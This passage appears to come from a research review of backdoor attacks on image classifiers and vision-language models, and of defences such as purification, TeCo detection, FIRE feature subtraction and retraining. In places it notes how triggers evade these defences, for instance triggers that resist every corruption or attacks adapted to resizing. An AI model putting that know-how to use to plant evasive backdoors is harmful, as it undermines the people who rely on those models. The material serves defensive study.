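The alternative triggers are also less practical than a sticker, because Abad and colleagues computed a separate one for each image and model.

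Many patterns can activate a backdoor, but they are a tiny fraction of all possible patterns, so a resized or shifted trigger is unlikely to become one of them by accident. When Abad and colleagues altered images to cause any error, the target class was among the least common wrong answers. For WaNet on CIFAR-10, it came up in only 1.03% of cases. This agrees with the low success rates of displaced patches.

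### Traces in pixels, features and parameters

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) compared the traces that ten attacks leave in pixels, features and parameters (the network's weights), using four datasets and mainly ResNet-18. In the pixels, it measured how much the triggered image differs from the original. In the features, it measured how clearly triggered images form a separate group. In the parameters, it looked for channels (sets of neurons that share a filter) that respond unusually strongly to the trigger or have unusual influence on later layers.

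No attack left the smallest trace in all three places: pixels, features and parameters. BppAttack left the smallest trace in the pixels, and Adap-Patch left the smallest in the features. Adap-Patch uses visible patches but gives some of the triggered training images their correct labels, which weakens the link between the patch and the target label. Grond, which spreads the backdoor over many neurons, left the smallest trace in the parameters. It was also the most balanced attack across the three, but in its worst category its trace was larger than those of about 42% of the other attacks.

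On CIFAR-10, BppAttack changed colour values by at most about 5 levels, but its silhouette score was 0.50, almost the same as the 0.51 for a *BadNets* patch. This score is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when they are well separated. Across all the attacks, measures of pixel change had an average rank correlation of −0.09 with the feature measures and −0.28 with the parameter measures, so a defender who sees no trace in the pixels has no reason to expect a small trace in the features or parameters.

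Failed attacks complicate these comparisons, because a trigger that the network never learned leaves few traces in it. In one run, Adap-Patch worked on only 30.1% of CIFAR-10 images. Tajalli and colleagues repeated the ranking without the runs below 60% success, and again without those below 80%. The same three attacks ranked highest each time, but Adap-Patch had only two runs left after the 60% cutoff and one after the 80% cutoff.

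In their 2025 study of how backdoors show up in parameters, Xu and Koffas cite earlier work observing that invisible triggers can stand out more in the features than visible ones. They conjecture that, because an invisible trigger changes the pixels less, the attack can succeed only if the network turns that small change into a more influential feature.

The measurements by Tajalli and colleagues support the claim on some datasets but not others. On TinyImageNet, with 5% of the training images poisoned, the silhouette scores were 0.34 for WaNet and 0.43 for BppAttack, compared with 0.30 for the *BadNets* patch and 0.34 for the blend. On CIFAR-10, WaNet scored 0.38, lower than either visible trigger.

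Xu and Koffas also tested how well attacks survive pruning, which removes suspicious neurons from the network. Averaged over four pruning methods on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 33.9% for the BadNets patch and 39.7% for the blend, but 2.6% for WaNet and 7.4% for BppAttack. This fits their conjecture, because a few very influential neurons are easier to find and remove. Narcissus fits less well, because it kept a success rate of 84.5% despite its faint pattern.

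### Changing or checking the input

A defender who can't inspect the network has to work with its input images. A single transformation, such as flipping an image or shrinking and padding it, stops simple triggers but fails against many others. *DeepSweep* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) therefore combines several transformations with some retraining, using six transformations selected from 71 tested on known attacks. The defender first applies some of the six to clean images and retrains the model on them for a few rounds, then passes every incoming image through a second combination before the model classifies it.

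DeepSweep substantially reduced the success of eight attacks and outperformed five earlier defences, including a four-pixel shrink-and-pad. Qiu and colleagues required the transformations they selected to preserve accuracy on ordinary images. They don't present the result as a general solution. The selection depends on known attacks, and they explicitly exclude semantic triggers. Since DeepSweep changes both the model and the input, its success doesn't measure how fragile the triggers are.

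Shi and others proposed zero-shot image purification in 2023. It blurs the picture to damage any trigger and then uses a diffusion model, trained in advance on ordinary pictures, to restore the lost detail. The defender needs neither the classifier's weights nor examples of the trigger.

Diffusion purification can restore the trigger along with the picture. *BadToken* (2025) reports that purification weakened an attack on the vision-language model LLaVA but did not stop it. The purified pictures were high quality but still contained recognisable triggers, especially patches. The diffusion model has no information about which details belong to the trigger, so a purifier that restores pictures faithfully is likely to restore a conspicuous patch too.

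Later methods try to avoid this trade-off. *BDFirewall* (2025) calls the results of existing purification unsatisfactory and removes triggers in stages suited to how visible they are. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) notes that blurring and similar steps often lower image quality. Its method describes the picture's content with tags and numerical summaries, which guide an image generator in restoring the picture. Yu, Meerza and colleagues report that the method reliably removes backdoor behaviour from classifiers, CLIP-style models and image generators while preserving what the picture shows.

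#### Detecting triggers by their uneven fragility

A defender can also use a trigger's fragility to detect it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* that backdoored models lose accuracy on clean images at similar rates under most kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise or compression, but on triggered images some corruptions quickly disable the backdoor while others hardly affect it.

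The TeCo detector applies 15 corruptions to each incoming picture at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it records the lowest level at which the model's answer changes, or 6 if the answer never changes. It then computes the standard deviation of the 15 numbers and flags the picture if it exceeds a threshold. With only five corruptions, a clean picture might give 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, a standard deviation of 0.49. A picture with a trigger patch that withstands noise and colour changes but not blur might give 6, 6, 6, 1 and 1, a standard deviation of 2.45.

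TeCo needs only the model's predictions. Liu and colleagues tested it on seven attacks, five datasets and four network architectures, including transformers. Its AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered image above a random clean one, was about 10% higher than that of the competing methods. TeCo leaves the images unchanged, so it affects clean images only when it flags them by mistake. However, it can require up to 75 extra classifications per image, and it doesn't recover the correct label.

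TeCo can miss a trigger that is equally robust to every type of corruption. If the target label survives every corruption at every level, TeCo records a 6 for all 15 corruptions and the standard deviation is zero, lower than for a typical clean picture. Liu and colleagues consider such a trigger hard to make. After testing attacks designed to evade TeCo, they suspect that triggers are unevenly robust because one network is trained on two tasks at once, and that existing kinds of trigger can hardly avoid this.

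### Subtracting the trigger from the features

FIRE, the method that *Kill it with FIRE* introduces, corrects the features while the network is processing a picture. It needs about 100 clean images and a separate detector, such as TeCo, to flag suspicious pictures. The defender computes the clean images' average features at several depths in the network. As flagged pictures arrive, FIRE estimates the trigger's effect at each depth as

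b = ½ (μ_flagged − μ_clean) + ½ (μ_flagged − μ_degraded)

where μ_degraded is the average for copies of the flagged pictures with blur and altered colours. The second term assumes that such changes damage the trigger more than the pictured object. FIRE subtracts b from the picture's features, starting at the shallowest depth, and runs the rest of the network. It outputs the first answer that differs from the original one.

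For the first flagged picture, μ_flagged is that picture's own features. The formula then replaces them with the midpoint between the clean average and the features of the degraded copy, which removes much of the information about the object. With more flagged pictures, the differences between objects average out and the trigger's common effect remains.

The table compares FIRE with two input defences on triggered CIFAR-10 images. For the defences, it gives the percentage of images labelled correctly, which is a stricter test than avoiding the attacker's label. Without a defence, the network labelled at most 5.3% of these images correctly.

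| Trigger | Clean images, no defence | Shrink and pad | Zero-shot purification | FIRE, first flagged image | FIRE, tenth flagged image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 91.9 | 67.4 | 27.2 | 22.6 | 86.2 |
| Blend | 93.6 | 33.8 | 45.0 | 25.4 | 64.0 |
| BppAttack | 91.1 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 29.4 | 78.2 |
| FTrojan | 93.6 | 78.9 | 61.0 | 29.4 | 67.7 |
| Input-Aware | 91.3 | 62.4 | 40.2 | 24.6 | 72.1 |
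| WaNet | 91.2 | 65.6 | 33.6 | 17.6 | 71.4 |

By the tenth flagged picture, FIRE did better than purification in all 21 combinations of attack, dataset and network, and better than shrinking and padding in 19. At the first flagged picture, it did better than purification in only nine, so it would be weakest against an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

Shrinking and padding also recovered more correct labels than purification in 17 of the 21 combinations, and took 3 to 5 milliseconds per picture instead of about 1.4 seconds. Part of the reason may be the small size of the pictures, since a blurred 32-pixel image gives the diffusion model little information to use. The FTrojan result allows a rough estimate of how much purification damages the picture itself. If purification removed that faint pattern completely, the damage would be the gap between 61.0% and the clean accuracy of 93.6%.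 Purifying the clean images too would have measured this damage directly.

FIRE's effect on clean accuracy is also unknown, because the paper measures only triggered images. Replacing 10% or 20% of the flagged pictures with clean ones lowered FIRE's accuracy on triggered CIFAR-10 images by an average of 1.2 and 4.3 percentage points, respectively. The harm to the clean pictures could be greater, because FIRE looks for an answer that differs from the original, and if the original was right, every other answer is wrong. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pictures could therefore lower clean accuracy by up to five percentage points.

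#### The right depth depends on the trigger

In a separate test, the defender knew the trigger and could compare 100 images with and without it. Subtracting the average difference at the best depth in the network brought accuracy to within one percentage point of clean accuracy in 10 of the 21 combinations. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller network, correcting FTrojan's faint texture gave 93.5% accuracy at the shallowest of five depths but only 38.9% at the deepest. For WaNet, accuracy was 13.3% at the shallowest depth and 89.7% at the third. Input-Aware, which uses a different pattern for each image, needed correction at the deepest, which gave 88.1% accuracy.

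This fits the earlier distinction between what different triggers keep constant. FTrojan adds nearly the same pixel changes to every picture, so its effect is uniform from the first layer. WaNet changes different pixels in each picture, so its effect becomes uniform only after several layers have processed the edges. Using a deeper layer than necessary does harm, because deeper layers discard details of the original object.

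#### Retraining against a shift in features

Iwahana and colleagues use the shortest shift into the target class to repair the model permanently. The defender adds this shift to the features of clean images and retrains the model to still give the correct labels. The defender needs no triggered images, but does need clean data equal to about 5% of the training set. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. On traffic signs, the success rate fell from 99.0% to 2.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.3 points. The repair was least complete for the *BadNets* patch on CIFAR-10, which still succeeded 10.9% of the time.

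### Why a broken trigger is not a removed backdoor

Shrinking input images doesn't change the model's weights, so the original trigger will work again if the owner later uses the model without the resizing step. An attacker who knows about the resizing can also adapt, for example by strengthening the trigger or placing it so that the resized patch lands in its trained position.

Retraining and pruning do change the weights, but a low success rate afterwards still concerns only the triggers in the test. A better measure of what remains would be

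ASR_repaired(S′) − ASR_clean(S′)

for many different triggers S′, where the second term is the success rate that the same search achieves on a model that never had a backdoor. Without it, ordinary adversarial examples would make almost every repair look like a failure. With only the original trigger, almost every repair looks like a success. Abad and colleagues have measured the first term for alternative triggers, and the second is still missing.

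Iwahana and colleagues' repair is a promising candidate for such a test because it targets the shift in features instead of a particular pattern. They report success rates only for the original triggers, so their results don't yet show whether the repair also blocks other triggers that produce the same features.

### Which defences should work on latent and semantic triggers

The tests of TeCo, FIRE and Iwahana and colleagues' repair used only attacks that alter existing pictures with patches, blends, warps or other pixel changes. Any conclusion about triggers such as smiles, sunglasses or dogs therefore has to come from how the defences work and from a few related experiments.

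Resizing and compression should have little effect on a smile used as a trigger, though they may weaken a fine skin texture. Purification has a more basic weakness against semantic triggers because it is designed to preserve what the picture shows. The dog trigger, for example, survived an autoencoder. SemPurify would probably keep it too, since a good description of the picture would include the dog. Latent triggers may be more vulnerable when they consist of a subtle change that a generator does not preserve. This could explain why diffusion-based cleaning partly weakened the latent trigger that Xiang and colleagues planted through Stable Diffusion.

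TeCo should also have difficulty detecting semantic triggers. Blur and noise make sunglasses and the rest of a face harder to recognise in much the same way, so the model's answers might change at similar levels of each corruption. If the unevenness TeCo looks for comes from training on two tasks, as Liu and colleagues suspect, it could still work. Running it on existing semantic backdoors would be a simple test.

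Defences inside the model are more promising because they don't need the trigger to have a fixed shape. FIRE's results for WaNet and Input-Aware show that a trigger can change different pixels in each picture and still cause a common shift deeper in the network. A smile or a pair of sunglasses may also cause such a shift. FIRE's use of degraded copies would help less, though, since a trigger that withstands blur contributes little to the difference between a picture and its blurred copy. Subtracting the shift could also remove legitimate content. If the trigger is a smile, the network should still be able to recognise the face without it, but if the trigger is a dog, a captioning model would lose the features it needs to describe the dog.

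The closest test of such a repair involves DFST, an attack that uses an image-generating network to change the style of the whole picture, such as by adding sunset lighting. DFST had the highest silhouette score, 0.52, among the attacks that Tajalli and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. In Xu and Koffas's tests, ordinary retraining on clean images cut its success rate from 100% to 2.1%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The same retraining left the blended trigger's success rate at 99.6%. A broad, natural-looking trigger can therefore be easy to remove from the model even if it would be hard to remove from the picture. But the result depended on the repair, as one pruning method, which removes neurons that are inactive on clean images, left DFST's success rate at 93.8%.

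An owner can also test for semantic triggers by grouping ordinary photographs by content and measuring the model's accuracy on each group. A trigger that appears in 0.5% of photographs barely lowers overall accuracy, but in a test set of 10,000, accuracy on the 50 photographs that contain it would fall from perhaps 90% to nearly zero. Software that tags image content could automate many of these comparisons, as long as its tags include the feature the attacker chose.
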